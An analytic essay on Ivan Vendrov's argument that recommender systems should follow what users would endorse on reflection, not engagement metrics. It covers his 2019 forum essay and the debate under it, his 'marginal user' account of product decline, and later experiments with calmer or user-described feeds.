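# Ivan Vendrov on technology and AI that people would endorse on reflection

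## What it means to endorse a technology on reflection

Ivan Vendrov is an AI researcher and essayist who has argued since 2019 that software should serve what people would want after thinking it over. In his view, most popular software instead optimizes for clicks, watch time and return visits, which are easier to count.

The Org's *Ivan Vendrov*, an undated directory entry, lists engineering jobs in Research and Search at Google, a startup called Omni that Vendrov co-founded, a technical staff position at Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), and a current job as a researcher at Midjourney, which makes image generators. Only the Anthropic job comes with dates. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, published in his newsletter, Nothing Human, Vendrov (2026) describes a junior role at a company of about forty people and events from October 2022 to May 2023. He also posts on two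 discussion sites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, and has recently written about language models on LessWrong.

### The standard

Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon set out the idea in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 7 May 2019. Effective altruists try to work out where money and careers do the most good, and they call a problem worth both a "cause area". Vendrov and Nixon proposed one that few of their readers had considered, aligning recommender systems.

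A recommender system is software that narrows a very large number of items to a few for a particular user. The central examples are the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage, Netflix, Twitter and Instagram. Search engines and shopping sites are less central examples, because a user's query already gives the software some idea of what they want. An engagement metric is a measure of use that a product team tries to raise, such as clicks, time spent, or the number of people who open the app on a given day. Teams like these metrics because they are easy to collect and influence. Vendrov and Nixon object that the metrics correlate only weakly with what users care about, while thousands of engineers work to raise them.

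They use "aligning" a recommender to mean any work that brings it closer to its users' values. A better aligned system would take less effort to steer and be less likely to show people something traumatising or grossly manipulative. It would also give more weight to the user's "extrapolated volition", meaning what users would want to do "if they had more information and more time to deliberate", rather than what they feel like doing in the moment.

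Reflective endorsement is a handy name for that last standard: the approval a person would give to a product, or to its effects on them, once informed and given time to think. The name isn't Vendrov's. It was another commenter under the essay who contrasted what users want in one moment with what they might endorse "upon reflection". In his own replies on the forum IvanVendrov (his username there) writes of a user's "deliberative retrospective judgment", meaning a considered verdict given afterwards. The nearest wording with his name on it is in a co-authored paper. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, note that many people report watching more television than they "retrospectively endorse". (Vendrov's and Nixon's employer had kept both their names off earlier versions of that paper.)

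Extrapolated volition is what a person would want with more information and more time to think. Since nobody has had either, someone has to infer it. A retrospective judgment is an answer that a person has actually given, so a company can collect it. These answers are at best evidence about extrapolated volition, and the quality of that evidence depends on how much the person knew and how long they thought.

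### One viewer, four answers

Suppose someone watches three hours of video a night, nearly all of it light entertainment. When asked what they would like to see, they say only documentaries. They then log their viewing for a week, review the log, and find that it comes to 21 hours. After some thought, they decide to keep one hour of light entertainment a night and give up the rest.

Economists call what a person's behavior suggests they want a revealed preference. This viewer's revealed preference is for three hours a night, and a recommender trained on it will keep offering episodes. Their stated preference, what they said when asked, is for documentaries only, and a recommender that followed it would remove every comedy. On reflection, they want seven hours of light entertainment a week, fourteen fewer than they were watching and seven more than they first said they wanted.

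The viewer chose one hour because of what they learned from the log, not as a compromise between the other two answers. Perhaps they hadn't known the total, or had forgotten that they spent the first hour laughing with somebody and that the third ran past midnight. They gave the documentaries-only answer by picturing the kind of person they would like to be, without looking at how their evenings went.

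Momentary pleasure also differs from endorsement on reflection. If the app asked the viewer every ten minutes how much they were enjoying themselves, they might rate the third hour as highly as the first and still, thinking it over, prefer to have slept. They might give a slow documentary low ratings while watching it and later be gladder to have seen it than anything else. Someone who is reflecting will weigh their enjoyment along with other things.

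The standard does not favour less television. Another person could look at the same 21 hours and be content with them, in which case their behaviour would match their considered judgment. Stray and colleagues suggest that companies do a similar exercise by showing users a summary of the past month's recommendations and usage, asking them to spend some time on it, and then having them rate how happy they are with it or how well it matches their goals.

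### Older versions of the idea

In his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. His best-known case is the unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. The desire for the drug is a first-order desire, and the wish about which desire should move them to act is a second-order one. An addict who takes the drug anyway can truthfully say that they acted against their own will. A viewer who wants the next episode, but wishes that this want didn't decide their evening, is in a milder version of the same position. Frankfurt's addict already feels the conflict, while Vendrov and Nixon's standard also covers people who would only feel one if they saw the log.

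In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, took that extra step from what people want to what they would want if they knew more. He asked readers to imagine two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You guess that the diamond is in box A, so you choose box A, but it is in box B. In a sense you wanted box B all along, and Yudkowsky used "volition" for that sense. In his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, a very powerful AI would work out what humanity as a whole would wish for if people knew more and thought longer, and would act where those wishes agreed. Vendrov and Nixon use the same word for a smaller task, in which a recommender has to work out what each user would want to watch if they knew more and thought longer.

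David Sobel's 1994 article on "full information accounts" of well-being pressed a well-known difficulty for philosophers who define a person's good as whatever that person would want with complete knowledge. To choose between possible lives with complete knowledge, you would need to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend on not knowing about the others. Someone who has sampled everything modern society offers can't at the same time know what it is like to be an Amish person who has never heard of most of it. You could imagine living the lives one after another, with your memory wiped in between and all the memories restored at the end, but Sobel doubted that anyone who had done this could weigh them fairly.

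Vendrov and Nixon ask for "more" information, such as a week's log, because nobody could have all of it. But "more" has no natural stopping point. With the log alone, the viewer keeps one hour. A record of how they slept might reduce that to half an hour, and a reminder of how lonely last winter was might raise it to two. Somebody has to choose which facts go into the summary, and with a commercial recommender that person will probably work for the company.

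### The argument and its weak points

Vendrov and Nixon never number their steps, but together with Vendrov's later comments the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Companies tune recommenders to raise engagement metrics.
2. Engagement metrics are a poor guide to what users care about.
3. A user's informed and considered judgment is a better guide.
4. Companies can collect or predict enough of these judgments to steer by them.
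5. So a recommender that companies tuned to considered judgments would serve its users better than the present ones do.

(They had a further reason for caring, and it was their main one: they expected the work to be good practice for aligning much more powerful AI. The argument about users doesn't depend on it.)

The claim that engagement is a poor guide has less support than the 2019 essay suggested. Vendrov and Nixon originally wrote that recommenders were damaging relationships, reducing cognitive capacity and radicalising people. In the comments, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote for the Alignment Newsletter, reviewed the four sources they had linked. Two were news articles, which he ignored on principle. One was a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm. The last was about phones and cognitive capacity, and Shah didn't see why recommenders were any more to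 blame for that than email. Vendrov agreed, and since 18 October 2021 the essay has included a note that the evidence for concrete harms is "quite weak and speculative".

This is a smaller problem than it might seem, because a metric can be a bad guide to people's wishes without harming their friendships. But the remaining evidence is mostly self-report. For example, some people say they watch more television than they would endorse, and some social media users behave similarly.

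Stray and colleagues write that arguments in AI alignment, political philosophy and bioethics converge on the claim that considered judgments are better. These arguments support trusting informed reflection in general, but nobody has to accept them about video in particular. A person who thinks about their viewing for a week may just end up with a more elaborate explanation of their guilt.

The commenters questioned most strongly whether companies could find out what these judgments are. One, who worked on Netflix's recommender, was puzzled by the essay's question of why recommenders aren't already aligned, and asked how anyone would measure alignment. The commenter wrote that people would certainly prefer Netflix's suggestions to a random selection, so the system was already aligned in that basic sense, but that without a measurement no one could tell whether further work was making progress.

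The same complaint applies to Vendrov and Nixon's own figures. They estimated that people use the big services for a total of 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million person-years every year. They assumed that aligned recommenders would raise people's wellbeing during those hours by 1%, which gave a loss of a million quality-adjusted life years annually (one is a year lived in full health). The hours come from company statistics, but the 1% is a guess, and they acknowledged that the total loss could be off by a factor of a hundred either way.

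The Netflix worker got several answers. One commenter, who had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations after spending more time there than they wanted, proposed a minimal test of whether a system is aligned, which is whether the user is better off than if it didn't exist. The test is clear, but it needs a measure of "better off". Another commenter suggested mini-publics, small groups of citizens who deliberate on behalf of everyone else, but conceded that these might produce values to aim for without directly producing anything to measure.

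The most practical reply was about user research that a company could start right away. It could survey people about whether Netflix is improving their lives and compare their answers with how much they let autoplay choose what they watch. It could also run an experiment that gives less weight to what people watch late in a session, when they are probably choosing less actively, and see whether they start searching for things instead of taking whatever comes next. Both methods give only an indirect sign of considered approval, so someone would have to compare the results with real considered judgments from at least some users before trusting them.

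In a follow-up, apparently the same Netflix worker accepted the general point but explained why it was hard to act on. People say they want uplifting documentaries but watch reality crime shows, and only a small fraction of them rate anything. If Netflix served what people say they want and more of them cancelled, that might mean their true preference was not to have Netflix. The worker added that Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, not hours viewed, so if people pay for what they want, the company's interests should already match theirs.

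This is partly right, because paying a monthly bill is a slower decision than letting the next episode start, and so a bit closer to a considered one. But it is a single yes or no about the whole catalogue, and people forget to cancel. The viewer with the log might happily pay for Netflix both before and after cutting down to an hour, so Netflix would learn nothing from the payments about the two hours they regretted.

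None of IvanVendrov's seven forum comments answers the Netflix worker, though one comes close to conceding the point. In it, Vendrov writes that most companies would start optimising for a robust and well-validated metric of alignment with user value if they had one, even if that somewhat reduced short-term growth. He names differential privacy as a model, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much published data can reveal about any one person. So he too thought the metric was missing. Two years later, Stray and colleagues still listed useful measures of alignment as a research direction. They could cite existing wellbeing surveys, but no standard test for recommenders.

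Shah's other objections assume that companies do collect considered judgments. Vendrov had told him that optimising for deliberative retrospective judgment was likely to be hugely positive in most possible worlds, including those where recommenders aren't causing any particular problem. Shah replied with ways it could go badly.

In one, a company can afford to gather only thousands of these judgments, so it trains a model to predict the rest. The model then rates something dreadful highly because nothing like it came up in the examples. Shah imagined it promoting posts that encourage suicidal people to go ahead, because it had learned that encouraging people to do what they want is good. The scale makes this worry plausible. Facebook's users alone spent about a billion hours a day on the site in 2017, so thousands of judgments would cover almost none of that time and the model would have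 to guess at nearly all the rest. When someone proposed mini-publics as a remedy, Shah said they might help, but repeated that a company would still have to predict most judgments because collecting them all would be far too expensive. He also repeated that nobody knew how hard the prediction would be, and nobody in the thread resolved that question.

He also worried about whose judgments the company would have. If the people who reflect on their viewing are earnest types, the system will learn to push everyone away from "mindless fun", including those who wanted some. Vendrov and Nixon's definition rules this out in principle, because it concerns each user's own volition and not the average reflective person's. But a company with a few thousand answers and a billion users has to apply some people's answers to others, so the problem remains in practice.

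People may also be bad at reflecting on what they want. Asked for a considered verdict, they might rule out all "unvirtuous fun", find the result joyless and stop using the product. The viewer who wanted only documentaries ruled out such fun in their first answer and needed a week's log to correct it. So Shah's point applies most strongly to quick surveys that pass for reflection. It also applies somewhat to slower methods, because shame doesn't reliably fade when people see their total hours, and no one in the thread had evidence on how often it does.

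Shah granted that whether it would be bad for people to leave depends on whether the product was doing them good. He tended to think it was, because most people he knew, unless they were fixated on productivity, either liked these technologies or didn't mind them. The Netflix worker's question about cancelled subscriptions raises the same uncertainty. When people stop using a recommender that has been changed to follow their considered wishes, the change may have been based on a wrong estimate of those wishes, or the old version may have been keeping people who would rather have been elsewhere. The number of users falls by the same amount either way, and a company that depends on customers who are about to leave has a strong incentive to assume the estimate was wrong.

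## Why popular software stops serving its users' considered wishes

In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon thought that nobody yet knew how to build a recommender that follows people's considered wishes, and that companies would want one as soon as somebody did. They didn't think commercial incentives were the main obstacle. In *The Tyranny of the Marginal User* (2023), Vendrov blamed the incentives instead, and admitted that he did not yet know how to fight them.

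### The 2019 account

In their 2019 essay, Vendrov and Nixon asked why no company had already built an aligned recommender. If people would be better off with one, and companies can make money by making people better off, then some company should have done so, because large profits don't usually go unclaimed. They saw three possible explanations. Aligned recommenders might not be worth much commercially. They might be very hard and expensive to build. Or the solution might be a public good, which everyone could use once it existed, so no single company would gain enough from paying for it. Vendrov and Nixon settled on a mixture of the second and third explanations.

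They expected aligned recommenders to follow the path of AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made deep learning popular for recognising images. Google neither invented nor funded AlexNet, but invested immense sums once it had worked. The open problems in aligning recommenders were awkward to fund because they spanned machine learning, product design and social science. But once someone had shown that aligned recommenders were practical and profitable, they expected companies and investors to invest heavily. They therefore thought aligned recommenders were inevitable, and that extra research could only bring the date forward.

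They estimated that in the best case, one good paper or prototype, taking one to three person-years, would bring the date five years closer, and that in the worst case extra work would achieve nothing. Their median guess was that ten to thirty people working for three to five years would bring it three years closer. They also thought it virtually certain that the model was wrong somewhere, and put the chance that it was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined their analysis at about 30%.

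One commenter suspected that the biggest obstacle was principal–agent problems, where the people making a decision have different interests from those they are supposed to serve. Another said the problem was political and not a research problem, since the algorithms already did what their creators intended. A third pointed out that Facebook could already train a classifier to detect inflammatory political news and let users turn it off, and suggested that advertising or a lack of competition might explain why it hadn't.

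Vendrov's reply contains about half of the 2023 argument. He guessed that 99% of Facebook's users would never touch the switch, so it would not change any number the company tracked, and no engineer or product manager would have a reason to add it. But he thought users would ignore it mostly out of distrust, which better research could fix. They might miss an important national story or a close friend's post, or find that the software had classed their favourite comedian as inflammatory.

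As evidence that research was the bottleneck, he cited Twitter's call for ways to measure the "health" of its conversations and Facebook's decision to demote news. This evidence is fairly thin, because a company can easily ask academics for ideas, and Facebook may have had its own reasons for wanting less news. He also doubted that monopoly was the problem. He wrote that recommenders compete fiercely for people's time and that a monopoly might even be better, because it wouldn't have to compete for attention.

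A few years later, Vendrov still had some faith in markets, at least on the separate question of how to respond to AI. He recalls telling an Anthropic co-founder, around the time the company offered him a job in 2022, that government would act on AI far too late and that "our strategy has to rely on the market and on civil society".

### The marginal user

The 2023 essay opens with OKCupid, a dating site. When Vendrov first tried it about seven years earlier, people wrote a long essay about themselves and answered hundreds of questions, and the site gave each potential partner a match score from 0 to 100%. He found the scores "eerily good". By 2023 he saw the site as just another copy of Tinder, where people look at a face and swipe. He thought the same thing had happened to nearly all popular consumer software, including Google Search, and says he watched it happen from inside Google for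 six years.

Vendrov's explanation begins with pricing. Most apps charge everyone the same amount, often nothing because advertisers pay, so a user who gets enormous value from the app brings in no more money than one who barely cares about it. Even the second user is worth having, because the company can show them ads and because of network effects, which make it harder for a rival to lure people away as more of them use the product. So the company gives its designers and engineers a target such as daily active users, the number of people who log in within 24 hours.

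Most existing users will log in tomorrow whatever the designers do today. Design choices mainly change the number of users by affecting people who are close to leaving or joining. Vendrov calls such a person the marginal user, and argues that a company with a billion users puts its energy into attracting the next one.

The team then A/B tests each change, showing the old version to one randomly chosen group and the new version to another. If fewer people in the second group log in, the team drops the change. Loyal users would eventually leave if the company neglected them, but people are slow to abandon an app, and everyone on the team will have been promoted before those users leave.

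He illustrates one such test with a caricature called Marl, who has one working thumb and gives an app about 1.3 seconds to catch his attention. A well-meaning designer adds a small "see less like this" button under each post. Marl will never press it, and it takes up a few pixels that might have shown him a puppy or an infuriating headline. Without those, he switches to TikTok and doesn't come back. The number of daily users falls, so the company doesn't ship the button.

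This is a harsher claim than the 2019 comment about Facebook's switch, where nobody added the control because it would not have changed any metric. Here the control makes the metric worse, so even if a designer builds it in their own time, it will be rejected.

### An invented example

Suppose an app has 1,000 daily users. A new control makes the app worth 5 more units to each of 900 users, who would have kept using the app anyway. The other 100 are marginal users who get 1 unit each from the app, and 3 of them leave because the control annoys them.

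The 900 gain 4,500 units and the 3 who leave lose 3, so total value rises by 4,497 units. Daily users fall 0.3%, from 1,000 to 997, so a team whose target is daily users rejects the control.

With only 1,000 users, the team couldn't distinguish the loss of three people from chance. With a billion users, the same 0.3% is three million people, which an A/B test will easily detect. A larger company can therefore detect and remove smaller annoyances, but the 4,497 units go unmeasured at any size.

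The example leaves out network effects, which benefit users as well as protecting the company. A dating site, for instance, is worse with fewer people on it. But the rejection would be good for users overall only if each of the three departures left everyone else 1,499 units worse off, which is a lot to lose when someone who barely used the app leaves.

It also assumes, more importantly, that the people who like the control were already logging in every day. Suppose another 90 people opened the app nine days in ten, and the control brought them in every day. The average daily count would rise by nine, more than making up for the three who left, and the control would pass. The number of daily users can therefore be a reasonable guide to quality while a product still has many occasional users to win over. Vendrov's argument works best for products that their fans already open every day, which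 might partly explain why he saw apps getting worse with age.

Vendrov's own cases are mixed evidence. His account of OKCupid's decline is one user's recollection, and he says he has since become sceptical of matching people by numbers. He lists the site among Match.com's acquisitions, and writes that companies serving Marl tend to buy good tools and kill them. But Match.com bought OKCupid in 2011, so it had already owned the version he loved for about five years. He also praises Reddit and Craigslist for keeping their software frozen in time. That is fair for Craigslist, but Reddit introduced a redesign in 2018, although it let people keep using the old version.

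### Marl as a state of mind

Near the end of the essay, Vendrov adds that Marl isn't always a person, and that everyone has been Marl at some point, scrolling half-consciously in bed or reaching for a phone to escape a painful memory.

This changes the argument a lot. If Marl is a separate person, the invented app has a conflict between two groups of users, and the company sides with the group that cares less. That is bad for the 900, but Marl wouldn't necessarily regret what he gets, since he might still like puppies after a week's thought. The argument bears directly on reflective endorsement only if Marl is a mood, because then the 900 and the 100 can be the same people at different times of day. Someone who would be glad of the button on Sunday morning closes the app because of it on Tuesday night, and the A/B test records only what they did on Tuesday night.

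Joe Edelman, a co-founder of what became the Center for Humane Technology, responded to this point in a comment under the essay. He suggested that if everyone has some Marl in them, companies could leave certain kinds of engagement out of their metrics instead of sorting users into better and worse ones.

Vendrov takes Marl's tastes as given, but companies may also be shaping them. In an interview described in Sustainable Media Center's *The Funhouse Mirror* (2026), the New York University psychologist Jay Van Bavel said that platforms both feed audiences what they crave and manufacture conflict because it is profitable. An interview in an advocacy group's newsletter is weak evidence, but if he's right, a company that designs for people's least thoughtful moments may cause more of them.

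### Would subscriptions help?

The Netflix worker in the 2019 comments argued that a company funded by subscriptions should want what its customers want. The invented app shows that this argument has some merit. Suppose the company charges everyone 1 unit, the most that the marginal users will pay, and earns 1,000. The control is worth 5 units to each of the 900 loyal users, so the company could add it, raise the fee to 6, lose all 100 marginal users and earn 5,400. A company that charges nothing has no fee to raise, however happy its loyal users become.

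But the company has to think of raising the price. In an ordinary A/B test both groups pay the same fee, so the team will see only three cancellations. Even a company that sets its price carefully will still focus on the customers who are barely willing to pay it. In a 1975 paper on monopoly and quality, the economist Michael Spence showed that a firm charging everyone a single price decides whether an improvement is worthwhile by what this marginal customer would pay for it. Whether the improvement is good for customers as a whole depends on what the average customer would pay. When those two amounts differ, the firm chooses the wrong quality, even without advertising.

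OKCupid, Vendrov's leading example of decline, is a problem for the subscription argument too, because its owner, now called Match Group, earns nearly all its money from paying daters rather than advertisers. A dating company also loses two customers when it makes a lasting match. One commenter in 2019 remembered Netflix itself getting worse. Ten years earlier, its recommendations had seemed to be based almost entirely on how highly people would rate a film, which helped the commenter find good ones, but the company had since moved to other metrics. Netflix has also sold a cheaper plan with advertising since late 2022, so some of its income now depends on hours viewed.

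Advertising adds further pressure because advertisers pay for users' attention rather than for the number of users. Suppose a redesign drives away ten people who love a site but visit for only ten minutes a day, and attracts five who scroll for two hours each. A company that charges each user a flat fee would lose five fees overall and should undo the redesign. A company that sells ads would keep the redesign, because it would lose 100 minutes of viewing a day and gain 600. Charging users by the hour would push a company in the same direction.

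This result depends on my assumption that the devoted users spend little time on the site, like hobbyists who visit to read one good discussion. If the people who care most about a site also spend the most time on it, advertising gives the company a strong reason to look after them. Vendrov gives no figures on which case is more common, and it probably differs between a specialist forum and a video app.

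### When loyal users leave

If neglected users eventually leave, a company that planned far enough ahead would treat them better. Vendrov argues that this doesn't happen because nobody on the team will still be there to take the blame. That explains why an individual designer ignores the long run, but the company's owners will still be around, and they have a strong reason to measure the long-term effects.

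A big company can discover that it is slowly wearing out its users' patience and give up short-term income to stop, as Google has done at least once. *Focusing on the Long-term*, a 2015 paper by Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang of Google, describes experiments that ran long enough to show users changing their habits. People who were shown poor ads learned to ignore ads in general. Partly as a result, Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

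This is a favourable case, however, because the harm showed up as fewer clicks on ads, which Google was already counting and which cost it money directly. Counting clicks will never reveal that a person who keeps logging in every day wishes they didn't, however long the experiment runs.

The 2019 and 2023 explanations also disagree here. Vendrov had expected most companies to adopt a trustworthy measure of value to users if researchers gave them one. Suppose the invented app's managers had such a measure and could see the 4,497 units. They might start promoting people for raising it, in which case research was the bottleneck. But if the app is free, those units never become income, and a manager who ships the control still has to explain the missing 0.3%. In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon had set aside the possibility that aligned recommenders aren't worth much to the companies that would run them.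 The marginal user argument is a reason to take that possibility seriously again. I think a measure is still necessary, because companies can't reward gains in value they can't see, but it is unlikely to be enough for free products.

Shah had asked in the comments why altruists should expect to do better than the companies' own staff unless there was a gap between what companies had reason to do and what was good. In his later argument, Vendrov described such a gap, though he did not measure it.

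### How much harm?

The only estimate was the 2019 guess that a million quality-adjusted life years are lost annually. The company figures that Vendrov and Nixon list add up to 2.14 billion hours a day, slightly less than the 2.4 billion they used, and they note that recommenders don't account for all of that time. A much bigger problem is that they assumed a 1% loss of wellbeing, which they called conservative.

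The 1% is a loss relative to better recommenders, so it would still be a loss even if today's recommenders did people some good. Vendrov could therefore accept Shah's criticism of the evidence for concrete harms and keep the main argument. For the same reason, studies of whether social media is bad for people test the estimate only indirectly.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues, is one of the best of those studies. It reports two large randomised experiments run before the 2020 American election. People who stayed off Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who stayed off for only the first of those weeks. For Instagram the difference was 0.041. An improvement of 0.060 would move a person from the 50th percentile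 to about the 52nd.

The average effect on mood seems to be real, negative and small, at least for those two services in the weeks before a tense election. That fits Shah's doubts about dramatic harm better than it fits the essay's original warnings. But the research compared using Facebook with leaving it while friends stayed on. To find out whether the 1% is roughly right, someone would have to build a feed that follows people's considered preferences and randomly assign users to that feed or the ordinary one.

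## Designs that follow considered preferences, and what tests show

Vendrov and Nixon sketched three feeds of roughly this kind in 2019, each in a sentence or two. The first would filter out posts that make people angry. The second would take account of long-term goals that users described in their own words, and the third would ask users once a month how they wanted to divide their time. Researchers and companies have since tried parts of the first two.

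### Turning down anger

A recommender of this kind would rank posts partly by the emotional state the user wants to be in. Vendrov and Nixon's example uses affective computing, software that detects or predicts emotions. The software would estimate how angry a post is likely to make someone, and the recommender would remove or demote the worst posts, including ones the user would probably have clicked on.

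But anger is sometimes the right response. Vendrov and Nixon gave the examples of genocide and the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. Someone who asks for a calmer feed probably doesn't want to miss news like that, but software that predicts only whether something will anger them would hide it. It would also hide any political position that reliably upsets people, whatever its merits. Vendrov and Nixon weren't sure whether that would be worse than promoting the positions that cause outrage.

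The closest thing to a large test of such designs is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a browser extension to rearrange Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 American presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative, which 1,400 people received, moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and moved down insults and moral outrage. It lowered an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.042 standard deviations, a small effect.

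Across all five alternatives, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. So a company won't necessarily lose usage by making such a change, at least on desktop computers (the extension didn't work on phones). People's wellbeing didn't measurably change, but they reported slightly worse experiences on average. Most of that decline came from two alternatives, one that added news and one that showed people politically surprising posts. The feed with less outrage had no statistically significant effect on experience.

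However, the researchers chose the aim of reducing anger, and none of the participants had asked for it. The experiment therefore shows that a calmer feed is practical and roughly how it affects people, but not whether they would want one after thinking about it. A proper test of the 2019 design would have to let each user choose a level and ask them some weeks later whether they still agreed with it.

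### Describing long-term goals

In the plain-language design, users would tell the recommender their long-term goals, such as getting fitter, getting into college or seeing more of their friends, and it would adjust its suggestions slightly. Someone who wanted to get fit would still see comedy, but exercise videos would move up a few places. Someone who wanted to see friends would get more insistent alerts about good events nearby.

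Vendrov and Nixon liked language because people can convey more in a sentence than in a click or a rating. Existing controls also took too much effort. Facebook already let people rank particular friends' posts higher, but almost nobody did. Vendrov attributed users' neglect of settings switches mostly to distrust. Another commenter replied that, if so, researchers would have to work on trust as well as alignment. Vendrov agreed and admitted he had assumed that people would come to trust an aligned system.

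In February 2026, Meta announced a plain-language feed control for Threads, its text-based social network (*Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026). A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of, such as podcasts, and Threads adjusts their feed for three days. They can also copy someone else's request by reposting it. The feature launched in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

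This is the interface that Vendrov and Nixon imagined, except that requests expire much sooner, after three days. That is about right for Meta's examples, a live basketball game and a television show that the user hasn't caught up on. But a person who wanted to spend less time on politics this year would have to repeat the request more than a hundred times. Requests are also public, so few people will use the feature for anything embarrassing, which includes much of what people regret about their feeds.

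People can also find it hard to write a good request. One participant in *Bonsai* (2025), a study of a tool that builds feeds from written descriptions, said the tool had made them realise how difficult it was to put their interests into words. Another felt bad about writing explicit rules for which news to see, even though they thought ordinary feeds create an echo chamber too. Some participants wanted to give examples of posts they liked or disliked instead.

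Software can help with this by asking questions. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, interviewed users about gaps and awkward cases in the feeds they had in mind, then built those feeds on the social network Bluesky. Participants significantly preferred them to feeds built from descriptions they had written without help. An interview also gives people longer to think, so their answers are probably a bit closer to their considered preferences. To address the problem of trust, *PILOT* (2025) tried showing users a list of their stored preferences, where they could pause, edit or delete each entry, or go back to an earlier version of the list.

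Shah worried that plain-language controls might leave people more polarised than they were under the old algorithm. He imagined users who think their political opponents are terrible and ask for examples, without ever asking for examples on the other side. A recommender that prompted users for their long-term goals would avoid some of this, since few people have a goal of despising their neighbours, but a control that accepts any request would still let users ask for such one-sided examples.

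### Setting a monthly balance

In the last design, users would receive a monthly summary of how they had divided their time between, for example, politics, sports, entertainment and educational content. They would then set an ideal division, and the recommender would steer towards it. This design comes closest to reflective endorsement, because users would choose after seeing how they had spent their time.

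Vendrov and Nixon don't say how the steering would work. One simple rule would take the predicted chance that the user watches a video, then add half of its category's target share minus its actual share. Suppose someone spends 50% of their time on politics and wants 20%, and spends 5% on educational videos and wants 35%. A politics video with a 30% chance of a view would score 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.50) = 0.15. An educational video with a 20% chance would score 0.20 + 0.5 × (0.35 − 0.05) = 0.35, so it would rank higher.

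If the person skips the educational videos, they stay short of their target and the recommender keeps offering more. The company can't tell from this whether the target was wishful thinking or the videos were dull.

Percentages also don't show total viewing time. The viewer who wanted to cut light entertainment from 21 hours a week to seven watched almost nothing else, so their percentages might barely change after the cut. They would need an extra category for time away from the screen, which a company that sells advertising has little reason to add.

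In their 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues mention that some technology companies have used versions of this retrospective review, sometimes under the name "the regret test", but they don't give any results.

### How companies already do it

Most of that paper is about what companies were already doing, which Stray and colleagues call "values engineering". People label examples according to some value, and the company uses those labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories.

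In the case of clickbait, a company first notices that misleading headlines are a problem and decides which headlines count as clickbait. It then pays people to label some headlines and trains a classifier to recognise clickbait among the rest. Finally, it changes the recommender. It can train the ranking model to avoid clickbait, approve new versions of the software only if they reduce clickbait, or move individual items down as it serves them.

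Facebook's "time well spent" changes are the best-known case. In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, reconstructed the method from public statements. Facebook surveyed a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen, on the site or elsewhere. It also built a model to predict which posts would lead to meaningful interactions, and ranked those posts higher.

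Facebook estimated that changes to its video recommendations, including showing fewer viral videos, had reduced time on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, in the quarter before that announcement. This is good evidence that Facebook was willing to give up some usage, but it doesn't show that the remaining hours were any better. Stray and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had published information on outcomes.

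Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal documents that revealed more. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses them to reconstruct the formula. For each post, Facebook predicted the probability of each kind of interaction, multiplied it by a fixed weight and added up the results. A reshare had 30 times the weight of a like. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the user was to the person posting.

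Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and no chance of a reshare, and another has a 1% chance of each. Leaving out closeness, the first scores 0.10 and the second scores 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.31. The second post scores about three times as high, despite being a tenth as likely to get a like, because a reshare counts 30 times as much as a like.

By 2019 Facebook had realised that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and divisive posts were reaching more people. In 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5, which would put the first post in the example back on top. But it kept a high weight on comments, and Narayanan points out that divisive posts reliably attract comments. He thinks this second change may have backfired too, though there are few later documents to check.

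Facebook asked people what they found meaningful, but ranked posts largely by predicted comments and reshares, which are still engagement metrics. Narayanan also describes a later attempt that stayed closer to what users said. Facebook surveyed users about which posts were good or bad for the world and trained a model on the answers. The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook used a weaker version. This is roughly what one would expect from Vendrov's 2023 argument about incentives.

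YouTube had a better result, according to one of its vice presidents in an interview that Stray quotes. The company stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one called "World's Worst Parents" with a picture of a baby in a cooking pot. Watch time was down half a percent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above its old level, which the vice president attributed to people seeking out more satisfying videos. This is a single account from an interested party, but if it's accurate, a three-week test would have missed the later gain.

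A smaller case in the 2021 paper comes from the Dutch news publisher FD Mediagroep. In *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (2020) re-ranked the publisher's news recommendations to favour "dynamism", which Stray and colleagues describe as timely and fresh content. In two online studies with more than 1,200 users over six weeks, readers moved towards more dynamic articles, and the recommender stayed as accurate as before. The result is cleaner than Facebook's, but dynamism is an editors' value, and Lu and colleagues didn't set out to learn whether readers, on reflection, wanted fresher news.

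Stray and colleagues made a similar complaint about values engineering in general. Companies deal with one problem at a time, often after it has spread, and each fix can take months or years. They address the problems that designers and their friends notice. A fix can also create a worse problem, as when a company switches from optimizing for clicks to optimizing for time spent and replaces clickbait with compulsive use.

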